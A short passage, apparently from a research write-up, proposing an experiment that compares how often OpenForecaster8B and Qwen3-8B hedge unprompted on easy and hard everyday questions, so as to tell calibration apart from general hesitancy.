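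None of these experiments measured how often a model hedges when nobody has asked how confident it is. To measure this, a researcher could put the same everyday questions to OpenForecaster8B and Qwen3-8B without mentioning confidence, and count how often each hedges when it is right and when it is wrong. Many of the questions should be easy, such as the capital of France, because saying "probably" more often on those would suggest that the model had only become more hesitant. More hedging on hard questions, such as those about obscure awards, may be justified.
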